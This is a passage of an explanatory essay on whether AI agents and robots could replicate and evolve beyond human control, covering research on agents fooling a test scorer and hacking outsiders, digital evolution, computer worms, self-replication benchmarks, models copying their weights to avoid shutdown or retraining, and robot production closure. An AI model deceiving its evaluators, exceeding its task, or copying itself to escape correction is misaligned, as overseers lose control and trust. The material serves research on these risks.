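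This looks like an example of Hamilton's rule. About 95% of the agents were instances of one unreleased research model, so the relatedness (r) between most of them was close to 1. Volunteers also often gave up little, because many thought they had already spoiled their own chances with the scorer. An agent that gives up a 5% chance of passing to raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each loses 0.05 expected passes, while the others gain 3 in total.

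But natural selection among the agents can't have caused this behaviour. OpenAI had launched all of the agents, so passing the test didn't lead to more copies of an agent. Agents of the same model also had the same weights whether they volunteered or refused, so selection had no inherited difference to act on. One OpenAI researcher offered a simpler explanation: the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. It is also unclear what a "sacrifice" meant for the model, because ending one run left the weights unchanged.

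The agents' treatment of outsiders was closer to what Hendrycks fears. They often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, but most carried on. A few held back, including one that refused to join and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hacked account. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. The agents tried hard to deceive the scorer, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they tried to hide from people.

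Developers have reason to keep models that do well on tests. If some of those models do well by fooling the scorer, and nobody notices, developers will end up selecting for the ability to fool scorers. The models that spread this way might have no interest in surviving, but they would be good at looking better than they are.

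## Programs that copy themselves: evolved software, computer worms and AI models

A model that scores well by fooling a scorer still relies on its developers to copy it. Some programs copy themselves, and in a few experiments such programs have evolved.

### Parasites in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), by the ecologist Thomas Ray, describes Tierra, a sealed environment for self-copying programs. Ray wrote one program of 80 instructions, which measured its own length, found free memory, copied itself there and started the copy. The programs took turns on a simulated processor. Tierra's memory held 60,000 instructions, and when it filled up, a routine called the "reaper" deleted some programs, generally starting with the oldest. Tierra also occasionally changed instructions at random, so some copies differed from their parents.

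Ray gave the programs no task. A program became common if it made many copies before the reaper reached it, and short programs had an advantage because they had less to copy. Some programs soon shrank to only 45 instructions and lost the code for copying. A program in Tierra could run a neighbour's instructions but not overwrite them, so these short programs used the copying code of complete programs nearby. Ray called them parasites. A single mutation could produce one by making a program misread where its own code ended.

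Parasites could not copy themselves without hosts. When they became too common, they crowded out their hosts, and their numbers fell until the hosts recovered. Later, hosts appeared that the parasites couldn't use. Then "hyper-parasites" appeared, which captured any parasite that tried to run their code and used its processor time to copy themselves. Once the hyper-parasites had driven out the parasites, programs evolved that could copy themselves only with the help of similar neighbours. Cheats 27 instructions long then evolved and exploited this cooperation.

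Müller and colleagues worry about cheats and parasites like these in the ecosystem scenario, but selection in Tierra mostly made programs shorter and did not make them more intelligent. The shortest program that could copy itself without help had 22 instructions.

### The programs that played dead

Avida, a later system of the same kind, gives programs extra processor time when they solve small logic problems. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which Joel Lehman and colleagues first circulated in 2018, collects cases in which evolving programs surprised researchers. In one case from Avida, Charles Ofria, one of the system's creators, wanted to study mutations without letting the programs get faster at copying themselves. He had the system pause after each mutation, measure the mutant's copying speed in a separate test, and delete the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

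Copying speeds levelled off for a while and then began to rise again. Ofria had been using the same input numbers in every test, and some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those numbers, so they passed the test and then copied quickly outside it. He then made the test inputs random, like those in the main population, but speeds kept rising because the programs now solved the time-earning problems only some of the time. A mutant that solved them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then out-copy its parent. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds in the main population and deleting any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

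These programs were too simple to intend deception. The test deleted only the fast copiers that appeared fast during testing, so the others survived. Retraining AI models against deception could likewise remove only the deception that testers detect. Ofria's remedy, measuring behaviour in use, would help with AI models too.

Ray and Ofria both used worlds that made evolution easy, since a mutated program often still ran. Ordinary software is more fragile. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) followed a 1,791-character Python program that tiny language models copied out for each new generation. Of 60 copies, 43 were exact, or roughly one error per 5,000 characters, and none of the other 17 worked. Tierra's programs also ran only on a simulated computer, so a copy that got out would have been meaningless data on a real one. Ray's and Ofria's systems show that parasites and test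 evasion can arise without intelligence, but not how likely either is among AI models.

### Computer worms

A computer worm spreads from machine to machine on its own, without the owners' permission. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one that reached about 6,000 machines by the usual estimate, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. He had programmed one copy in seven to keep running even if the machine already had the worm. Copies piled up and slowed the computers so much that administrators noticed within hours.

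A less disruptive worm might have lasted longer. A commenter on Boudry's essay makes this point about parasites in general, since a dead host can't infect anyone, and suggests that AI closely tied to people would also evolve to spread easily but do little harm. This argument holds only if the parasite needs its host for some time. David Moore and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that Slammer infected over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. A worm that spreads that fast loses little by disabling its host an hour later.

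Most worms cannot evolve towards gentleness or in any other direction, because their copies are identical. Boudry says that viruses and worms are "constantly mutating, sometimes deliberately polymorphic". A polymorphic virus disguises each copy differently, but the code that carries out its functions normally stays the same. Improvements nearly always come from a programmer who releases a new version.

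Boudry expects an arms race with feral AI, based on what he calls a natural experiment. Self-spreading programs have circulated since the 1980s, now among billions of machines, without taking over the internet or bringing down civilisation. One of his readers adds that every processor has an owner who wants it for something else, so an AI that tried to improve itself would have to steal a lot of computing power, which would be hard to hide.

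This record is good evidence that defenders can contain a program even after it has spread very fast. It is weaker evidence about AI. A conventional worm has fixed methods and runs out of targets when owners repair the flaws it relies on, but an AI agent could look for others. The record also contains few attempts at anything like a takeover. Criminals who rent out hijacked computers or demand ransoms need the internet to keep working.

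A blog post on the PNAS article, *Evolving AI* (2026), also compares evolving AI to bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics. It adds that AI could design its own changes instead of waiting for a lucky mutation, and concludes that such systems would be "essentially impossible to control". That conclusion goes too far, since doctors still cure most bacterial infections. But an agent that works out a new method for itself adapts without evolving, which may be the more immediate problem for defenders.

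### Asking AI models to copy themselves

To make a working copy of a model, someone or something must duplicate its file, install the software that runs it, start the model on a suitable computer and connect it to the agent program that lets it act.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested whether AI agents could do all this. They built 32 agents from freely downloadable models and gave each one ten trials. A trial succeeded if a separate copy of both the model and the agent program was running at the end and answered messages. Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once, and the best two succeeded in seven of their ten trials. With so few trials, the true success rate for those two could be from about 35% to 93%.

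Pan and colleagues gave the agents a lot of help. They told the agents to replicate and supplied login details for the target, a sealed-off section of the same physical server with a suitable processor. The weights and start-up scripts were already in the agents' folders. But the researchers did not supply a plan, and they deliberately left some necessary software off the installation list, so the agents had to notice what was missing. One successful agent used a model with only about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), small enough to run on a good personal computer.

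The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked at a wider range of skills. AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) divides autonomous replication into four abilities:

- obtaining the model's weights
- getting a copy running on new computers
- acquiring money or computing power
- keeping access to those computers and avoiding human control

AISI tested seven leading models on 20 kinds of task, using simulated versions of outside services where it could. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 kinds of task, but on only nine when given the hardest versions. This standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because a model that succeeds on only 7% of independent tries has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.93¹⁰).

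These tests didn't require any model to do the whole job in a single run. An agent with a 90% chance of completing each of 20 steps would complete all of them only 12% of the time, unless it could retry the ones it failed. AISI therefore says that a model that fails the individual parts probably can't replicate on its own, but a model that passes them might still be unable to.

AISI reported that models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the tests as "simplified self-replication". AISI stresses that the improvement appears only in controlled environments, and it thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they had trouble getting and keeping access to new computers.

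### From one machine to the next

In May 2026, researchers at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, removed some of the help. In the experiments of Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, an agent had to break into the target before it could install a copy there. A run counted as a success if the copy answered messages. The rates below leave out runs in which the model refused the task:

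| Model | Whose weights it copied | Successful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 of 36 | 33% |

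GPT-5.4 made a working copy in only 15% of its 82 runs, largely because it refused in 46 of them. But a company can't rely on refusals to stop a model whose weights are public, because anyone can retrain it to comply.

The Claude and GPT models run on their companies' servers and had no access to their own weights, so they installed copies of Alibaba's Qwen instead. This shows hacking skill but is not reproduction, because Claude installing Qwen increases the number of copies of Qwen, not of Claude.

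Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the first. The model copied itself to the second machine, that copy made another on the third, and the third copied itself to the fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, but it was a single demonstration. In repeated tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% for the first step, 9% for the second and 6% for the third.

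The targets were much easier than most real ones. The researchers built each with a single simple weakness, no further defences, and the processors and disk space the copy would need. They also told the agent which machine to attack and made each new target appear under the same name. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines on the open internet is probably the biggest obstacle, which they did not test. The weights of the larger Qwen model take up about 119 gigabytes, and few computers on the internet can run it.

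### Would a model copy itself unasked?

So far, these tests have measured what a model can do when told to. AISI had not seen any model try to replicate without being told to in its tests. But a person with bad intentions could give that instruction. Air and colleagues estimate that renting enough hardware for one of the smaller Qwen models costs one or two dollars an hour, which many criminals could afford.

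Models have also tried to copy themselves without being told to, in situations that researchers designed. Pan and colleagues gave agents an unrelated task during which they could discover that a person planned to shut them down, and some copied themselves to finish the work. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus read, during extra training, that it would be retrained to obey harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. They also cite Zhang and colleagues, who gave models control of a group of computers and pressured them to keep a service running. More than half of them tried to copy themselves.

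As with the renewable energy test, the models may have been pursuing a goal that copying themselves would help them reach, or they may have been continuing a story. The rates don't measure how often a model would try to copy itself in ordinary work.

### Anthropic's warning

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, once forecast that models might be able to replicate and survive in the wild "anywhere from 2025 to 2028", according to Futurism's *Anthropic CEO Says That by Next Year, AI Models Could Be Able to “Replicate and Survive in the Wild”*. On 12 October 2026, the company warned that small models could become able to replicate across the internet by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, according to The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* (2026).

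Anthropic considered cheap household devices, which often have poor security. In one experiment, it ran a Google model with 26 billion parameters across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes working together. It also tested whether models could spread through a simplified network. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps but struggled to complete the sequence. The more capable GLM-5.2 and still stronger models completed it, but only after Anthropic removed some of the security, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* (2026). RTTNews' *Anthropic Warns Smaller AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged it had not demonstrated replication through commercial data centres.

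Critics replied that models are too big to move efficiently and could not gather enough computing power to operate independently. Some accused Anthropic of "vendor exaggeration", and others took the warning as a hypothetical rather than a prediction.

The objection about size is strong for large models. Over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second, the 119 gigabytes of the larger Qwen model would take about 13 hours to send. A 26-billion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter needs only 13 gigabytes, which would take about an hour and a half. Split across 15 boxes, it would take up less than one gigabyte on each. Such a copy would still run slowly, because the boxes are weak and must keep exchanging data. Anthropic accepts that early replicators would probably be slow, but expects them to be hard to shut down because there would be no central machine to switch off.

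The date is the weakest part of the warning because it assumes that small models will keep improving at the same rate and that success on a simplified network will carry over to real devices. Anthropic sells AI and has an interest in being known for safety, but the accusation of exaggeration doesn't refute the experiments. Anthropic had itself been relaxing its rules on replication. Air and colleagues note that its safety policy once listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would require stricter safeguards, and that the 2026 version dropped it from that list. OpenAI had also moved replication to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company can release a model.

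### Could the copies evolve?

Exact copies of a weights file cannot evolve, so Hintze, an artificial-life researcher at Dalarna University in Sweden, tried several ways of adding variation. The experiments mostly used models tens of thousands of times smaller than the ones people chat with.

In one version, each model wrote out, with occasional errors, a short program that trained the next model. Hintze started with a model that copied itself exactly only about 5.5% of the time, and added lines of code in which a mutation would alter the training slightly instead of breaking the program. He kept a population of 100 on a fixed computing budget. After 16 generations, natural selection had raised the rate of exact copies to 92%, mainly through two mutations that improved the models' training.

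An earlier run had selected for fast copying, whether or not the copies worked. A mutant that barely trained its offspring soon supplied 99 of the 100 parents. None of those offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

In another version, the models mutated their own weights directly. They played a simple game, catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. The first model got half of the trials right. Hintze ran 400 populations for up to 5,000 generations each, and the average score among working models never rose above 60%. At the highest mutation rate, harmful changes accumulated in the copying code faster than selection could remove them, and most populations died out.

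Twelve populations survived at that rate because, in each of them, a mutation disabled the line of code that caused mutations. Models with this change took over because none of their offspring inherited a new fatal error. After that, every copy was exact and the populations stopped evolving. Selection for reliable copying had removed the variation needed for further improvement.

Hintze also had a real language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, train a successor on text it had written itself. After about two days of computing, the successor could reproduce the copying program almost perfectly. But on standard tests, its advantage over guessing was only about a third of its parent's. A lineage that reproduced this way would probably lose more knowledge with each generation.

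These results make it unlikely that large models will soon evolve by mutating or rebuilding their weights. Hintze did not test an easier route, in which a model could copy its weights exactly, then train the copy a little further on a collection of text that it inherits and changes. An agent could also pass on written instructions and notes without altering the weights. In the chain that Air and colleagues ran, each copy received the original instruction unchanged. If agents edited the instructions they passed on, and some versions led to more copies than others, the population would meet Lewontin's conditions.

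### What a lasting population would need

A feral population lasts only if its copies replace themselves before people remove them. If a copy makes n attempts to reproduce before its removal, and each succeeds with probability p, it leaves on average

R = n × p

new copies. The population grows if R is above 1 and dies out if it stays below 1. At a success rate of 33%, four attempts are enough, since R is then 1.32. At 6%, the copy needs 17.

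Air and colleagues found that one replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intruder. Ten days is long enough for 240 attempts of an hour each, so even with a 1% success rate, each copy would make an average of 2.4 new ones (R = 2.4). This assumes that the copy can find 240 suitable machines and that failed attempts don't expose it. The number of attempts and the success rate would also fall over time as easy targets ran out and owners reacted.

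No test has measured R on the open internet. The tests do provide some evidence about the five things that a lasting population would need:

| Need | What tests have shown | What they have not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Air and colleagues' agents took over prepared servers and ran copies there | Finding and holding enough suitable machines on the internet |
| Money | The models that AISI tested could handle cryptocurrency and persuade simulated people to pay | A steady income; passing the identity checks that banks require |
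| Upkeep | Pan and colleagues' agents installed missing software and fixed problems during set-up | Keeping copies working for months |
| Evasion of removal | Some of Pan and colleagues' agents avoided a shutdown when told to | Surviving a long search by security teams |
| Inherited variation | Hintze's tiny models evolved in a sealed environment | Large models that vary, pass on the differences and still work |

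A population could do without some of these. If it steals all its computing power, it may not need money, though theft makes discovery more likely. A population that earns enough to rent servers doesn't have to break into them, but it needs customers and a way to pass identity checks. The models AISI tested all failed its identity check, although AISI expected later models to do much better as image generators improved.

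Inherited variation isn't necessary for survival either. Exact copies could persist for years, as some conventional worms have, and do a lot of damage. They would be feral, but they wouldn't become fitter from one generation to the next. Defenders who learned to remove one copy could use the same method on the others.

Researchers have tested upkeep the least, because most experiments last hours. Over months, owners replace devices, update software and change passwords, and parts wear out. A program can restart a copy that has crashed or move it to another machine, but it needs a person or a robot to replace a dead power supply.

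## Robot bodies, energy and factories: the physical side of the competition

A robot could in principle replace a power supply, but something would have to repair the robot. Machines could do without people only if they could keep one another powered, repair what broke and build replacements. Humans sustain themselves, heal and reproduce on food, water and shelter, though they take a long time to grow.

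### A human body and a robot body

An adult's body uses about 100 watts on average, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day, which is roughly 2,000 calories of food. Figure, an American robot maker, advertises its Figure 03 humanoid with a 2.3 kWh battery that lasts about five hours. The robot therefore draws about 460 watts and uses nearly as much energy in five hours as a person does in a day. A charge usually costs less than a day's food. But a person can keep going for days without eating, while a robot with an empty battery can't walk to a charger.

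| | Human | Humanoid robot in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | About 100 watts | About 460 watts in use, on Figure's numbers |
| Running time | Weeks without food, days without water | About five hours, on Figure's numbers |
| Hands | Strong, precise and very sensitive | Sometimes as agile, but much less sensitive |
| Repair | Heals cuts and broken bones | People replace the broken parts |
| Lifespan | About 73 years on average | Unknown, since most models are only a few years old |
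| Price | A wage | About $13,500 for a child-sized model, $50,000 for a larger one |
| Making another | Two parents, nine months, about 20 years of upbringing | A factory and a long chain of suppliers |

Most robots cannot heal. Reflex, a New York company, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. At one bend a second, a wire would reach that number in under eight months of nonstop work. A human heart beats 20 million times in about 200 days, but it lasts for decades because its cells keep renewing their own parts. Engineers have made soft robots that can close a cut, but *Toward Autonomous Self‐Healing in Soft Robotics* (2025) warns that the extra parts needed for healing add weight and use energy, a serious drawback for a battery-powered robot.

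### What humanoids were doing in 2026

Makers shipped about 19,100 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, up from about 5,100 a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026). City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* reports a higher count of nearly 25,000 from the research firm IDC. Both counts are far below the roughly 66 million human births in the same six months.

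The robots' uses are hard to determine. TechNode reports that more than 70% of them went to industrial and commercial users. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* assigns more than 60% to entertainment, performance, research and collecting training data. The categories may overlap, since a robot hired to dance at a shop opening arguably counts as both entertainment and commercial use. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) say that most humanoids can't yet do much useful work and that people buy them mainly for research or marketing.

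Some humanoid robots do work in factories. A Figure 02 robot spent 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where it loaded 90,000 metal parts in just over 1,250 hours, according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*. That is about one part every 50 seconds. The robot did a single task in an area that people had prepared for it, while the workers around it switched between jobs and dealt with anything unexpected. eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026) reports that BMW was satisfied enough to expand its tests at Spartanburg and Leipzig.

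At a Chinese factory that makes wheel bearings, about a dozen Kuavo robots have handled more than 60,000 parts in a year with a success rate above 98%, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. They take 35–40 seconds to do a loading job that takes a skilled worker about 15. At that pace, a 2% failure rate would mean about two failures an hour for each robot. The reported "around 1,000 hours of runtime" must be the robots' combined total, because handling 60,000 parts at 40 seconds each takes only 667 hours. That means each robot has run for less than 100 hours on average, which is too little to show how long it will last.

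According to Centrum.cz, nobody has publicly shown that a humanoid on a factory line pays for itself. Binder (2026) calculates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a $30,000 robot working around the clock could do so in six weeks if it replaced a worker costing $30 an hour and worked just as fast. A Kuavo humanoid takes about 2.5 times as long as a human worker, so its work would be worth about $12 an hour. A study cited by Centrum.cz puts the price of a complete humanoid system at roughly $100,000–230,000. At $12 an hour, such a system would have to run nonstop for about one to two years to recover its price, not counting electricity, repairs and the wages of the people who correct its mistakes.

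### Rodney Brooks's doubts about dexterity

Investors expect robots to improve quickly. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks they are wasting their money. Fortune (2025) reported that he has called the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking". In September 2025 he wrote that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Scientific American contrasts this with the view of Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had called it "a few-years-away problem" that March.

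Touch is central to Brooks's argument in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. People rely on thousands of sensors in each hand to tell when a cup is slipping or a screw has caught its thread. Robot companies have trained their machines largely on recordings of people at work, which show how hands move but not what they feel. The roboticist Ludovic Righetti similarly told Hindustan Times that people can easily find a single grain of sand by touch, and that robot hands, however agile, can't match that sensitivity.

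The best reply is that much physical work doesn't need a good hand. Binder points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and that amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook that has no sense of touch. Surgeons have operated for years through robots that gave them almost no touch feedback. In all these cases human intelligence made up for a crude hand, so better AI might do the same. Binder adds that factories require dexterity because engineers designed them around human workers. A robot with a drill bolted to its arm, for example, doesn't need to grip one.

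Better control will take a lot of data. City News Service reports that a general-purpose robot model needs tens of millions of hours of recordings from real machines, and that only about 500,000 usable hours exist. This shortage may not last, because 10,000 robots each recording eight hours a day would gather ten million hours in about four months, and makers already ship more robots than that in half a year. But Brooks's objection would still apply if the robots could not sense touch well enough to record it.

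Binder's reply is strongest for production lines, where engineers can redesign both the product and the tools, and weaker for repairs. Somebody fixing a pump in a flooded basement has to cope with rust, dirt and awkward spaces, often working by feel. Machines that had to survive without people would face many jobs like this, and the whole system could fail if they couldn't do one of them.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

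In Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the robots defeat humanity and then find that they can't make more robots. *Robot Evolution* (2021) quotes the advice one of the last humans gives them: "If you desire to live, you must breed like animals."

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could do this. His design has four parts:

- **A constructor (A)**, which can build any machine from parts if it has a description of that machine.
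- **A copier (B)**, which duplicates descriptions without interpreting them.
- **A controller (C)**, which runs the constructor, then the copier, and puts the new description into the new machine.
- **Instructions (I)**, which describe A, B and C.

The constructor reads the instructions and builds a second A, B and C. The copier then duplicates the instructions for the new machine:

(A + B + C) + I → two copies of (A + B + C) + I

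Von Neumann's machine uses its instructions twice, first by following them and then by copying them. Because the machine copies the instructions, they don't need to include a description of themselves, which would need its own description, and so on without end. Living cells do the same with DNA, which they read to make proteins and copy when they divide, though von Neumann proposed his scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

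The scheme also allows evolution, because the copier passes on any change in the instructions. Most changes to the description of A, B or C would stop the offspring from reproducing. But if the instructions also describe extra equipment, such as a longer arm, that part can vary without harming reproduction.

For a modern robot factory, the copier (B) and the instructions (I) are the easy parts, since any computer can store and copy a design file. The constructor is much harder to build. Von Neumann also imagined his machine surrounded by ready-made parts, which a real machine would have to make or obtain.

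### Two experiments with real robots

Most research on evolving robots has taken place in computer simulations, where no physical bodies have to be built. In *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development* (2015), Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida used a real robot arm, which they called the "mother robot", to build small crawling robots by gluing cubes together. Some cubes were plain wood, and others contained a motor and a battery. Each crawler had a "genome" of one to five genes, and each gene specified how the arm should turn and attach one cube and how any motor in it should move.

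The arm put each finished crawler in a test area, where a camera measured how far it travelled in a few seconds. The fastest designs went into the next generation unchanged. The rest of that generation came from mutating designs or combining two of them, with faster crawlers more likely to become parents. The researchers ran this five times, with ten generations of ten crawlers each, and the average speed of the best three rose every time:

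| Run | Surface | First generation (cm/s) | Last generation (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hard floor | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 2 | Carpet | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 3 | Carpet | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| 4 | Soft foam | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| 5 | Soft foam | 5.0 | 7.2 |

This is evolution of physical machines, but in a breeder scenario. People chose speed as the goal, supplied the cubes, and took every crawler apart by hand so that the arm could reuse its parts. None of the crawlers could build anything, so only the mother robot could make new ones. The arm also limited what could evolve, because it could lift only 550 grams and half-built crawlers tended to fall over. In the fifth run a person held them steady, and the crawlers varied more in shape.

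*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) describes robots that assemble themselves without a mother robot to build them. They consist of identical 28-centimetre bars that can stretch by half their length and have magnets at both ends. A single bar can only crawl back and forth. Three bars formed a triangle and three more formed a star. The two shapes joined up, crawled off a ledge and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster on a downhill slope.

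The robot could also replace the bar it used as a stick. When that bar "died", it let go and rolled away, and the robot picked up a fresh one. In another test, a finished robot lifted six loose bars into position so they could form a new tetrahedron. This worked in three of the last ten attempts.

A person controlled the bars from a keyboard in all the physical experiments. When Wyder and colleagues simulated bars that moved at random, none of the 2,000 runs produced a tetrahedron. The bars cost over $200 each, and the robots couldn't make them. These robots can therefore grow and repair themselves only while someone supplies complete bars with charged batteries.

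### Production closure

A robotics entrepreneur told Hindustan Times that robots able to assemble others like themselves were less than two years away. Even if he is right, a robot that assembles another from supplied parts still depends on whoever supplies them. According to *Self-Concern Across Scales* (2022), self-replicating robots had only copied themselves from supplied materials, whereas organisms produce their own parts.

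Production closure measures how far a system of machines has got. It is the share of its own parts and materials that the system can supply for itself. Suppose robots and their factories make 95% of what goes into a new robot, and people supply the other 5%. If people supply enough for 5,000 whole robots a year, and each new robot needs 0.05 of a robot's worth, the most the system can build is

5,000 / 0.05 = 100,000 robots a year

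This limit holds however many robots there are. In general, if S is the outside supply and c is the closure, output can't exceed S / (1 − c):

| Closure | Most robots a year, with the same outside supply |
|---|---|
| 95% | 100,000 |
| 99% | 500,000 |
| 99.9% | 5 million |
| 100% | No limit from outside supply |

A limit on outside parts can go unnoticed until the system reaches it. Suppose there are 1,000 robots and each builds one more every year. They build 1,000 in the first year, 2,000 in the second and 64,000 in the seventh, so growth looks exponential. In the eighth year they could assemble 128,000, but outside suppliers can provide parts for only 100,000 a year. Unless someone has stockpiled parts, output stays at 100,000 a year. Exponential growth can continue only if the robots make nearly all their own parts or the outside supply keeps growing too.

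If its suppliers stop delivering, even a factory with 99.9% closure must stop production once its stocks run out, so measuring closure by weight can be misleading. A factory might make all of a 50-kilogram robot except for 50 grams of computer chips. That is 99.9% closure by weight, but the robot doesn't work without the chips.

Advanced chips are probably the hardest part to make. Their features are measured in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), and making them requires extremely clean factories and very pure chemicals. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns, and it relies on thousands of suppliers. A robot economy would need to reproduce this whole supply chain or use simpler chips, which would limit the AI it could run.

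Mechanical parts can also hold up production. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. Denain and Rivière estimate that if the world's entire output of two common types went to humanoids, it would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year. More dexterous hands need more motors and gears, so the same output would supply fewer robots with such hands. But making reducers takes much less precision than making chips and doesn't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think output could at least quadruple by 2030 and might grow 10 to 30 times if demand soared.

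### The industrial explosion

Some researchers expect closure to become nearly complete and growth very fast. *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 essay from the research group Forethought, sets out the case. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases: AI systems first direct human workers, self-copying machines then replace those workers, and finally factories build things with atomic precision.

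The essay estimated that the number of robot factories could at first double about once a year. It expected this growth to speed up because of Wright's law, the observation that a product's cost tends to fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If a robot's cost fell by 20% with each doubling, ten doublings would cut it by almost 90%. Robots that take less work to build can multiply faster. Davidson and MacAskill discuss doubling times as short as a week. At that rate, 20,000 robots would become 21 billion in 20 weeks, so material shortages would quickly end such growth.

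Binder argues that the economy could double every year without any new technology beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI). He assumes that AGI, meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, already exists and can control robots. He then takes American government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, and applies von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it puts all its output back into production. This gives a doubling time of about a year, or somewhat under two years if construction delays are included.

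Suppose machines could produce their own value in new machines every year and never wore out. If people took four-fifths of the output, about the share they consume today, the stock of machines would grow by 20% a year and double in just under four years. If all of the output went into more machines, the stock would double in one year. Real economies grow far more slowly because people consume most of what they produce, and because there is little point in building more factories when there is nobody to staff them.

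Binder considers whether a few jobs that machines can't do would prevent this. He argues that if humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and by then AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks. The 20-fold figure is 1 / 0.05, as in the example with 95% closure. Growth on that scale would transform the economy, but during that growth the machines would still depend on the people doing the last 5% of the work.

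His treatment of chips is less convincing. He finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely slow growth, but a higher cost doesn't account for machines that only one company knows how to build. The 2017 tables record how much industries spent on such equipment, not how long it would take to learn to make it, so we can't tell from them whether AGI would need a month or ten years to copy ASML's suppliers.

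Brooks also disputes that robots will keep getting dramatically cheaper. Chips became cheaper because engineers kept shrinking them, but a robot that lifts heavy boxes can't shrink very far. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that machines for physical work are perhaps four times as large as they need to be, so their price might eventually fall fourfold. But according to Hindustan Times, the average price of a humanoid from Unitree, one of the two largest makers, already fell by 72%, or a factor of 3.6, between 2023 and 2025. Part of the drop may have come from selling smaller models, and savings from mass production can't be repeated indefinitely. Brooks's argument about size still makes it unlikely that robot prices will fall as far as chip prices did.

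Factories also take time to build. Denain and Rivière studied six sudden surges in demand, including tanks in the Second World War and drones in Ukraine. Even in wartime, the United States took four years to create a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. If demand for useful humanoids surged at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5–3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million.

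Binder expects tens of millions of robots within a few years of AGI. The estimates differ partly because Denain and Rivière assume ordinary people run the factories and mostly leave out robots that help build robots. Their numbers are the better guide to the first few years, when there would be few robots to help. If closure then became nearly complete, Binder's doubling time would matter more than the initial number of robots.

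### Energy

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kWh) of electricity in 2025. At 100 watts each, the bodies of about 8.3 billion people use roughly 7,300 TWh of energy a year, about 15 times as much. Data centres would overtake human metabolism in about 19 years if their electricity use grew by 15% a year, or in four years if it doubled every year, as in Binder's calculation.

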